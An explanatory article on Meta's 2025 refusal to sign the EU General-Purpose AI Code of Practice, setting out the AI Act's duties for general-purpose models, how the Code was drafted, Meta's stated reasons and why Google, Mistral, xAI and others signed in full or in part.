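# Meta's refusal to sign the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

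## The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and the Code written to meet them

In July 2025 Meta, which develops the Llama models, declined to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed one of the three chapters.

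The law behind the Code is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates uses of AI according to their risk. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission (the EU's executive), explains that the law bans some practices, such as social scoring, and attaches conditions to others, such as software that sorts job applications. General-purpose models do not fit this scheme well, because a model that can translate, write code and draft letters has no single use to classify. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for them. The EU's legislators added Chapter V to cover them after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the debate. The dispute over the Code concerns that chapter, which the Commission alone enforces through its AI Office.

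### Who is a provider, and what every provider owes

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The Commission added a numerical threshold in guidelines of July 2025, which its *General FAQ* summarises. As a rule, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively,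 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The provider is the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company is still a provider if it gives the model away for free or has its headquarters outside the EU. Providers outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative inside it.

"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The Commission reads the phrase broadly, including downloads and access through a programming interface or a cloud service. It also includes a company that runs its model only inside its own chat application. A business that adapts somebody else's model rarely becomes a provider. The Commission considers it one only when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and even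 then the business has to document only its own changes.

Every provider has four duties under Article 53(1), which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces in the consolidated version of July 2026. Two of them concern documentation:

- Under point (a), the provider must write technical documentation and keep it current. It covers the model's architecture, how the company trained and tested it, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. The AI Office can demand this file, but the public never sees it.
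- Under point (b), the provider must inform companies that want to build the model into their own products. They need to know what the model can and cannot do, partly because they have duties of their own under the Act. The provider has to offer this material without waiting for a request, though it may protect its trade secrets.

Providers of models under a free and open-source licence escape both documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. They do not escape the other two, which deal with training data:

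- Point (c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The EU's copyright directive of 2019 lets companies mine text and data to which they have lawful access, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. A provider must identify such reservations and respect them, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".
- Point (d) requires a public summary of training content that is "sufficiently detailed" and follows a template from the AI Office. The Commission published the template in July 2025, as Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

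### Models with systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that depend on the model. The effect may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because that standard rises as the most advanced models improve, a model that once met it should in principle stop qualifying.

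The main test in practice is a fixed computing threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, a hundred times the indicative figure for a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments did not change this threshold.

The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, so a company can contest it. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after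 an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

In July 2025, the experts who drafted the Code's safety rules warned that a fixed compute threshold would fall behind advances in AI. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, proposed remedies including a higher threshold, a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, and criteria other than computation. Article 51 obliges the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. Until it does, a company with a large but unremarkable model has to rebut the presumption to avoid rules written for the most advanced models.

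A provider whose model carries systemic risk has four more duties. They come from Article 55(1), here in the version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
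- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. The Act's definition of a serious incident takes in deaths and serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment.
- It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure it runs on, with adequate cybersecurity.

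Article 55 sets out these substantial duties briefly, without specifying how many tests amount to an adequate evaluation or how much risk may remain after mitigation. The general duties have similar gaps. For example, the copyright duty refers to "state-of-the-art technologies", which could mean many things. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes the statutory duties as high-level obligations that companies may meet by different technical means, and the Code as guidance on how to do so.

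### How the Code came about

Article 56 of the Act left that guidance to a process outside the legislature. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the AI Office was to encourage codes of practice that covered at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It could invite all providers to help draft them, and civil society groups, academics, independent experts and companies further down the supply chain could support the work. The codes were due by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself and make them binding, which gave providers good reason to help with a voluntary text.

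The AI Office had independent chairs and vice-chairs draft the Code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 experts with developing the text, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The arrangement was unusual because the chairs could adopt wording that many participants disliked, whereas industry bodies in European standardisation work towards consensus. Model providers still had a privileged position, with their own workshops, while most other participants met the chairs only in large plenary sessions.

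The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, each quite different from the one before. The March draft contained eighteen commitments and the final text has twelve. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported on a letter from seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act and were alarmed that the third draft had made the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy "suddenly entirely voluntary". Meta later made the opposite objection, that the Code demanded too much.

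The final version of the Code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and just over three weeks before the duties began to apply. It still needed an adequacy assessment, a formal finding that following the Code is a suitable way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code on 1 August, the day before the duties began. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that they found it an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance.

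The EU has since replaced the paragraph on assessment through its amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission now decides alone whether a code is adequate, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The old paragraph also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity within the Union" by an implementing act, but the new one omits this clause. It was never clear what general validity would have meant for companies that had not signed.

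### What the three chapters cover

The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers. The Transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, on which a company can record the information it must be able to give the AI Office and the businesses that build on its model. The Copyright chapter describes practical ways to set up the copyright policy that the Act requires. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the small group of providers whose models carry systemic risk. Its signatories adopt a written framework for managing such risks. Before each release, they identify and analyse the risks, adding safeguards and repeating the process until they judge the risks acceptable, and then report to the AI Office on what they have done.

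Article 56 lists the public summary of training content among the matters for a code, but no chapter of the Code covers it. The AI Office prepared the template for the summary separately, and all providers must use it, whether or not they have signed the Code.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who owes it | Where the details are |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | All providers, except those with the open-source exemption | Transparency chapter (voluntary) |
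| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | All providers | Copyright chapter (voluntary) |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | All providers | Commission template (mandatory) |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, Article 55(1) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Safety and Security chapter (voluntary) |

Providers must fulfil the duties whether or not they sign the Code. Articles 53 and 55 each allow a company to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply. A company that uses neither "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Commission has already applied this rule to xAI, which must show by such means that it meets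 the transparency and copyright duties. Meta signed none of the Code's three chapters, so it must do the same for the duties covered by all three.

### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the latter date after the amendments. The AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office still prefers to start with technical talks and will use these powers where talks are not enough.

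A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has extra time, until 2 August 2027, to bring it into line, according to the amended text of *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change this deadline.

The date by which a provider must comply for a model depends on when it first offered that model in the EU. If it first offered the model in April 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply. If it first offered the model in September 2025, the duties applied from release, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. In December 2026, a single company may well have both kinds of model on the market.

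## Why Meta refused to sign

### The post of 18 July 2025

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in the post, which the financial news service TheFly quoted. He said Meta had reviewed the Code carefully and would not sign it because it introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

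He wrote that businesses and policymakers across Europe had also voiced criticism, and that 44 of Europe's largest businesses had called on the Commission to "stop the clock". He said Meta shared their concern that overreach would "throttle the development and deployment" of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European firms that wanted to build products with them.

Kaplan named no chapter, measure or article, and did not explain how a voluntary code would hurt the companies that build on such models. He probably meant that developers would release their models late in Europe, or not at all. In February 2025 Chris Yiu, a public policy director at Meta, had already blamed strict European regulation for the slow arrival of the company's AI-enabled Ray-Ban glasses, as Nover reported in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. But the Code was still a draft then,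 and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. The glasses are therefore evidence that Meta delays products over European rules in general, and little evidence about the Code itself.

### What Meta had said about the drafts

Kaplan had already rejected the Code five months earlier. On 4 February 2025, at a Meta event in Brussels, he called it "unworkable and infeasible" and complained of "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", according to Stieffatre (2025), in *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that he also said Meta would not sign the text in its present form. The Code was then in its second draft, from December 2024.

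The chairs revised the Code twice after that speech. Bitkom, a German digital association whose members include Meta's German subsidiary, judged the result simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the Act. It saw a chance for more legal certainty in the final text, but in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) it also warned of difficult risk assessments and a heavy administrative burden. Kaplan still refused, but gave different reasons. In February he had talked about infeasibility and open-source models, and in July he mentioned neither. The revisions may have fixed those problems but not others. Or Meta may have already decided by February, and no likely revision would have changed its decision.

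Meta was also lobbying to delay the law itself. Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026), the entry for Meta's German subsidiary in the German parliament's public register of lobbyists, lists a paper that the company sent to two federal ministries and members of parliament in May and June 2025. The August 2026 version of the entry gives the aim as a pause in implementing the AI Act and a better fit with the EU's copyright directive and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

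Kaplan also looked to Washington for help. In the February speech he said that the US administration was ready to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure the administration understood "what we experience". In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the Code as it then stood. "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act," the mission wrote in the letter, which Haeck (2025) reported for Politico in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*. Haeck found that the letter echoed many concerns of American technology executives and lobby groups. It therefore added political pressure to Meta's complaint but little independent support. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that after the Commission approved the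 Code on 1 August, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign.

### The companies' letter

The letter Kaplan cited came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported that the letter appeared on 3 July 2025 with 46 signatories. The initiative's website now lists 58. The signatories include the heads of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and ASML, several industry associations, and start-ups such as ElevenLabs.

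Kaplan partly misidentified the signatories. In the version of his post that TheFly quoted, he named Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP, but only Airbus and BNP Paribas are on the list. Siemens Energy, a separate company from Siemens, also signed. The chief executives of Siemens and SAP did want the AI Act revised, but according to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Roland Busch of Siemens had declined to sign a letter asking for postponement because he thought the proposal did not go far enough. LatestLY quoted a version of the post that mentioned "over 40" businesses without naming any, so Kaplan may have corrected it.

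The bigger problem for Kaplan's argument is that the signatories wrote the letter a week before the final Code came out, so they could not have been objecting to its contents. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and asked the Commission to propose a two-year pause in the AI Act, covering both the rules for high-risk uses of AI and the duties for general-purpose models. They wanted more time partly because the Code was late and had "yet to be released." The letter supports Kaplan's view that European regulation burdens companies, but it is not evidence that the Code exceeds the Act. Mistral signed both the letter and the Code.

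The Commission did not grant the pause. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that the Commission would not offer a general grace period at that stage. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said she would consider a postponement only if the Code was not ready in time, and the Code was ready a week after the letter. The EU later postponed only the rules for high-risk uses, half of what the companies had asked for.

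### A fuller version of Meta's case

Meta publicly made only a few general claims: legal uncertainty, overreach, infeasible requirements and hurdles for open-source models. Other critics gave more detail, which one can use to reconstruct a stronger argument than the one Kaplan published, though Meta may not agree with all of it.

The most useful source is a statement on the final text that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), a technology lobby group, published the day the Code came out. Other criticism concerns earlier drafts. In May 2025 ten business associations objected to the third draft in EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* and *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, two industry papers in the German lobbying register, criticize the second draft in more detail. Some of the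 measures criticized in these drafts may have changed before the final text came out in July.

Kaplan spoke only of "legal uncertainties", but he may have been referring partly to the code's open-ended duties. A developer plans a release months ahead and needs to know which tests and documents will be enough. The Safety and Security chapter gives no fixed list, and the AI Office may later disagree with a signatory's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. The second draft went further, according to *Key opportunities*. It expected providers to evaluate a model for all existing and future uses relevant to a risk, and nobody can list the future uses of a general-purpose model.

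CCIA Europe similarly objected to the Copyright chapter's "vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms". A company that commits to helping develop new ways for rightsholders to keep their work out of AI training does not know what those mechanisms will look like or how much it will cost to respect them.

Late guidance made planning even harder. CCIA Europe complained on 10 July that the Commission still hadn't published its guidelines on the duties, three weeks before those duties took effect. The Commission published them on 18 July, the day of Kaplan's post, as Kroet noted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

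However, much of this uncertainty arises because Article 55 is so brief, and that article binds Meta even though it didn't sign. By refusing, Meta avoided the commitment on new opt-outs, but it still has to work out what counts as an adequate risk assessment.

**Commitments beyond the law.** Kaplan said that some measures go "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". CCIA Europe named three examples, all from the Copyright chapter: a mechanism for handling complaints, specific requirements for search engines, and the work on new opt-outs. It also criticised the external evaluations of models, but for being too prescriptive and disproportionate. In May, however, EuroISPA and the other associations had objected that the third draft went beyond the Act by making companies involve third parties in risk assessments. The argument is that signing turns such measures into promises. If the Act does not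 require a complaints procedure, a company that has not signed can do without one, while a signatory that runs its procedure badly has broken a public commitment, which a regulator or rightsholder could use against it. CCIA Europe concluded that signatories were at a disadvantage to non-signatories.

The earlier papers explain why companies feared particular commitments. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* warned of "substantial liability risk" from unclear checks on third-party datasets. It also argued that compulsory external assessments could expose trade secrets and slow releases. *Key opportunities* objected that the second draft treated recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, as enforceable duties. It also argued that the draft reversed the burden of proof by requiring providers to show proactively that they complied with copyright law.

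These objections do not all apply equally to Meta. Requirements for search engines matter most to Google and Microsoft, which both signed. Guidance on a short legal text has to add detail, so the US Mission's point that parts of the Code are "not found" in the Act proves little. The main question is whether a given measure spells out a duty that the Act already imposes or creates a new one. An external evaluation, for example, might be a way to carry out the model evaluation that Article 55 requires, or an extra demand.

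Kaplan's remark about "unnecessary hurdles" for open-source models is the closest Meta came to a specific objection, but he did not say what the hurdles were. The likely argument is that some of the Code's duties fit badly with open-weight models because the developer loses control of them after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, change the safeguards and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If the weights are public, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run a private copy. The developer cannot see what happens to the copies or recall them, so it would struggle to monitor the model or learn of serious incidents. Any later improvement to the safeguards would reach only the users who chose to install it. Protecting the weights against theft also serves no purpose once they are public.

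*Key opportunities* made a related objection, though not about open weights. It argued that monitoring a model after release involves the developer in products that other businesses have built. It proposed that developers instead receive and investigate reports from those businesses. For an open-weight developer, this would be much easier than monitoring every copy of its model.

Of the three arguments, this one depends most on how Meta has released its models, and it suggests why Meta might have refused a text that Google and OpenAI could accept. But the Act itself requires incident reporting and risk mitigation for every model with systemic risk, including open-weight ones, so refusing to sign does not remove the difficulty. The argument also applies to less of Meta's work than it did in early 2025, because Meta now keeps its most advanced models closed.

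### Other motives

Copyright litigation may also have been a motive, though Kaplan's post does not mention it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued the company in a US federal court for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. On 25 June 2025, three weeks before Kaplan's post, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that, on the evidence before him, the training was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. He did not rule on a separate claim that Meta had passed pirated copies on to other people while downloading them.

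Signatories of the Code's Copyright chapter commit to keeping their web crawlers away from known piracy sites, and a company in the middle of such a lawsuit might not want to make new promises about where it gets its data. Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* reported the refusal together with the Code's restrictions on collecting copyrighted content. But the evidence linking the lawsuit to the refusal is circumstantial, consisting only of the timing and the overlap in subject.

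It is also doubtful that the lawsuit decided the matter. In July 2025, Anthropic was fighting a similar case over pirated books and had just lost an important part of it, yet it signed the whole Code. Meta could also have signed the other two chapters without the one on copyright, since xAI was able to sign only the Safety and Security chapter. Copyright may have made the Code less attractive to Meta, but it does not explain why the company rejected all three chapters.

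The refusal also fits into a wider conflict between Meta and the EU. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million for breaking EU competition rules. A spokesman for the White House's National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion". A week after Kaplan's post, Meta announced that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU from October. It called the EU's advertising rules "unworkable", the same word Kaplan had used for the draft Code, according to AFP's *Meta to ban political ads in EU due to bloc's 'unworkable' rules*.

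Meta had a habit of opposing EU rules in public, and Kaplan said openly that the company would take its complaints to the US government, so it is plausible that the refusal was partly a political signal. But opposition to EU rules was not enough to keep a company from signing. Google signed even though it had also criticised the drafts and one of its executives had said that the provisions on copyright and third-party testing went too far.

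Some campaigners suspect a broader aim of weakening the rules. In April 2025, two non-profits complained that large technology companies had structural advantages in the drafting. Civil society groups, publishers and small firms mostly had to upvote questions and comments with emojis on an online platform, according to a report covered by Euronews (2025). CCIA Europe replied that model providers made up only 5% of the roughly 1,000 groups involved.

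For Meta in particular, the German lobbying register is firmer evidence than the campaigners' complaint, because it records that the company asked for the AI Act to be paused. A company that wants a pause has a reason to refuse even a tolerable code, since each additional signature makes it easier for the Commission to argue that the rules are workable. This is an inference, but it doesn't assume a hidden motive, and it fits the general terms of Kaplan's post.

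### Meta's position since the refusal

Meta kept lobbying on the Code after refusing to sign it. On 5 September 2025, its German subsidiary sent a three-page paper to the federal economics ministry. According to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2025), the paper called for the EU to revise and harmonise the Code, the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models and the transparency templates. This suggests that Meta still cared what the Code contained. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) pointed out that the Commission treats the Code as the benchmark for compliance, which gives even companies that have not signed a reason to care.

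The company updated that entry on 29 June 2026 without withdrawing the request. It also sent the German digital ministry two more papers in February and March 2026, as part of its campaign for a pause in the AI Act. On 31 August 2026, four weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the entry for that campaign still contained the call for a pause.

Press reports from the autumn of 2026 show no change either. On 21 October, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) still described Meta as refusing to sign and cited Kaplan's earlier criticism of the EU's approach to explain why.

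## Why Google and Mistral signed in full and xAI in part

On the day the Code came out, *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that it was unclear which companies would sign or how many. Three weeks later, most of the large Western developers had committed to it. When Google announced its decision on 30 July 2025, Euronews described Meta as the only American technology giant that had said it would not sign.

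Some signatories had complaints very close to Meta's, so they are a useful check on Kaplan's argument. If a company disliked the same parts of the Code and signed anyway, dislike of those parts cannot fully explain a refusal.

### How signing works

A company signs the Code by emailing the AI Office a form signed by someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the signature as a signal that the provider intends to adhere to the Code.

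Only current and potential providers of general-purpose models can sign the Code. The European Commission set no deadline, but it asked companies with existing models to sign before 1 August 2025 so that the AI Office would know who planned to follow the Code when the duties began. Companies can still sign, and signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, which suggests that an old signature does not commit a company to later changes.

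On these terms, a company could sign the Code despite doubts, see how the AI Office applied it, and leave if the result was bad. A public withdrawal would, however, embarrass the company and probably attract the regulator's attention.

A company can also sign only some of the Code's three chapters, but it then cannot use the Code to show compliance with the duties covered by the chapters it leaves out. The Commission had clarified this before Kaplan's post, as MLex noted, so Meta turned down a partial signature as well as a full one. The Commission's rules mention opting out only of whole chapters, so a company that objects to one measure, such as the complaints procedure in the Copyright chapter, apparently has to accept it or opt out of the entire chapter.

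### Google

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, announced the signature in a short blog post, Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*. He wrote that the final version came closer than the first to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the AI Act and the Code still "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". He listed three worries:

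- departures from EU copyright law
- steps that slow approvals
- requirements that expose trade secrets

He wrote that any of these "could chill European model development and deployment". Meta's Kaplan had predicted the same harm in almost the same words twelve days earlier, but Google was still signing the code.

Their specific complaints overlap too. Kaplan said the Code went beyond the AI Act, and Walker said parts of the rules departed from EU copyright law. CCIA Europe's examples of overreach had all concerned copyright, and one of the industry papers on the second draft also raised the concern about trade secrets.

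It is less clear what Walker meant by approvals, because the Act does not require providers to get the AI Office's permission before releasing a general-purpose model. He may have meant the risk assessment and report that the Safety and Security chapter asks for before each release, since that work would delay the release.

Unlike Kaplan, Walker criticised the Act and the Code together. If the delays and the disclosure come from the Act, a company gains little by refusing the Code, because it has the same duties anyway. Kaplan's argument works only if the excess burden comes from the Code itself, so that a company can avoid it by not signing. Walker did not specify in his post how much of the burden he attributed to each.

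Walker wrote that Google signed in the hope that the Code, "as applied", would give Europeans access to first-rate AI tools. He put the possible gain at 8% of the European economy, or €1.4 trillion a year, by 2034. He also promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code proportionate. The words "as applied" matter because a company's burden depends heavily on how the AI Office interprets the Code's open-ended duties. Google seems to have decided that it would have more influence over that interpretation as a signatory.

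The signatories now have a forum for such discussions. On 2 February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help apply the Code consistently, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter on EU digital rules. Meta has had to make its case as a non-signatory, as in its September 2025 paper to the German economics ministry.

Google signed the full code, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) pointed out. That included the Copyright chapter, even though copyright was the first concern Google listed. Google also had more reason than Meta to leave that chapter out, because it contains requirements for search engines.

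Google found the Code tolerable despite having resources and objections similar to Meta's. Meta must therefore have judged the same burdens to be heavier, seen less benefit in signing, or had reasons that Google did not share. Google's decision does not show that the complaints were wrong, since Walker repeated them while announcing it.

### Mistral

Mistral is the closest comparison with Meta. It built its reputation on open-weight models, as Meta did with Llama, and it had also asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act by signing the companies' letter of 3 July 2025. It then became the first leading developer to commit to the Code, at most eight days after the letter. OpenAI became the second on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

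Mistral could lobby for a pause and still sign the Code. Once the Code was out and no pause was coming, Mistral had to comply with the AI Act in some way, and the Code was the official way to do it. Meta wanted the same pause and faced the same deadline, but decided to find its own way to comply.

Mistral appears to have said little publicly about why it signed, so its reasons have to be inferred from its business. It presents itself as a European alternative to American technology. In a Mistral AI paper, chief executive Arthur Mensch writes that a technological gap has left European citizens, businesses and governments "increasingly reliant on foreign dominance". He lists weaker influence in the world and exposure to digital threats among the consequences, and sees the gap as an opportunity for European companies to catch up and lead.

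Mistral works with the consulting firms Sopra Steria and Capgemini to offer "sovereign" AI to customers in defence, energy and the public sector, according to ActuIA, a French publication on AI. Sovereign here means roughly that a European customer does not depend on a foreign supplier. Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure tend to care about a supplier's legal compliance, and some have their own duties under the AI Act. A European supplier that refused to sign the EU's own code would have had to justify that decision to these customers.

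Mistral also had fewer alternatives. Meta can delay a product in Europe, as it did with its AI-enabled glasses, and earn money elsewhere in the meantime, but Europe is Mistral's home market. Mistral is much smaller and has fewer lawyers to devise and defend its own method of compliance, so the code's ready-made method was probably more useful to it.

Mistral, a developer of open-weight models, accepted all three chapters of the final text, so the text cannot have been obviously unworkable for such companies. This counts against the strongest version of Kaplan's complaint about "unnecessary hurdles" for open-source models, though Kaplan made that complaint about the second draft, not the final text.

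But Mistral is an imperfect comparison for Meta, because it offered Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, only as a service, while Meta made the weights of its main Llama 4 models public. The burden of the Safety and Security chapter also depends on which models carry systemic risk, so a developer gives up much less by signing if few of its models come under the chapter. A company with no such models, and no plans to build any, can sign the chapter voluntarily and specify which of its models it will apply the measures to. Mistral's signature is also weak evidence that the burden was small, because Mistral had so much to gain that it might have accepted a fairly demanding code for the sake of its European customers.

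### xAI

xAI announced its decision at the end of July 2025, after Meta's. It said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. The other parts, in the statement that The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quoted, contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions were clearly an overreach. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) described xAI's support as reluctant.

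Like Kaplan, xAI named no individual measure, but it did identify the subject it objected to most, which Kaplan had not. It criticised the AI Act as well as the Code, so part of its complaint was about duties that applied whichever chapters it signed.

xAI's choice to sign only the Safety and Security chapter is surprising at first, because that chapter is by far the longest and contains ten of the Code's twelve commitments. The Transparency and Copyright chapters contain one each. A company that wanted to do as little work as possible would have signed those two instead.

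xAI did not explain its choice beyond the statement, but there is a practical reason why it could make sense. The Act says little about how to carry out the safety duties, so official guidance is worth most there. Its documentation duties are more concrete, because annexes to the Act list what the documents must contain. A company can work from those lists without using the Code's form. This argument does not apply to copyright, where the Act is vague as well. There xAI seems to have disliked the guidance itself.

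As a result, xAI must show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties "via alternative adequate means", according to a note under the European Commission's list of signatories. The note was in the first version of the list, on 4 August 2025, and was still there in September 2026. By then xAI had not signed the other chapters or withdrawn from the one it signed.

Meta could have signed the Code without the Copyright chapter, or without the Safety and Security chapter if its main problem had been monitoring open-weight models after release. Meta signed none of the chapters, so it probably objected to something in every chapter or to endorsing the Code at all. The general wording of Kaplan's post is consistent with either explanation.

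### The other large developers

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed to the Code the day after it came out and explained in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency practices matched it. *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (MLex, 2025) reports that Anthropic had confirmed its commitment by the end of July 2025. Microsoft also signed that month. Nanna-Louize Linde, its vice-president for European government affairs, said the company wanted to build further trust in its models but added that the AI Act was complex and "would benefit from simplification".

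TechInformed, which quoted Linde, concluded that most of the biggest developers had signed despite their misgivings. It also quoted Wayne Cleghorn, a lawyer who took part in a working group on the Code. He called the text a consensus built under time pressure and a "best effort starting point" that would need to evolve. A company that shared this view could sign the Code without thinking it good, if it expected the text to improve.

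No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not been added since. The Commission names only signatories that agree to publication, so a company could have signed privately. This is unlikely, because a company that hides its signature loses much of the trust it could gain from signing.

The Chinese companies do not seem to have given reasons. They have the same duties as Meta for any model they place on the EU market.

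Like Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their best models and did not sign the Code. Mistral was the exception among the largest open-weight developers. This is weak evidence that the Code suits such developers badly, because the Chinese companies may have stayed out for other reasons, such as their distance from European regulators or the politics of signing a foreign code.

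Several signatories also release open weights, including IBM with its Granite models and Google with its Gemma models. OpenAI published two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, days after it appeared on the list of signatories. These open-weight models were smaller than the companies' best models, so they are weak evidence of how the Code would treat a frontier open-weight model.

### The list of signatories since August 2025

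On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, as Kroet, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, reported. It listed xAI separately. The number then rose slightly and fell sharply:

| Date | Full signatories | Changes since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 26 | First list |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Added: Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa. Gone: Re-AuditIA |
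| 1 August 2026 | 21 | Added: AI Studio Delta. Gone: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None |

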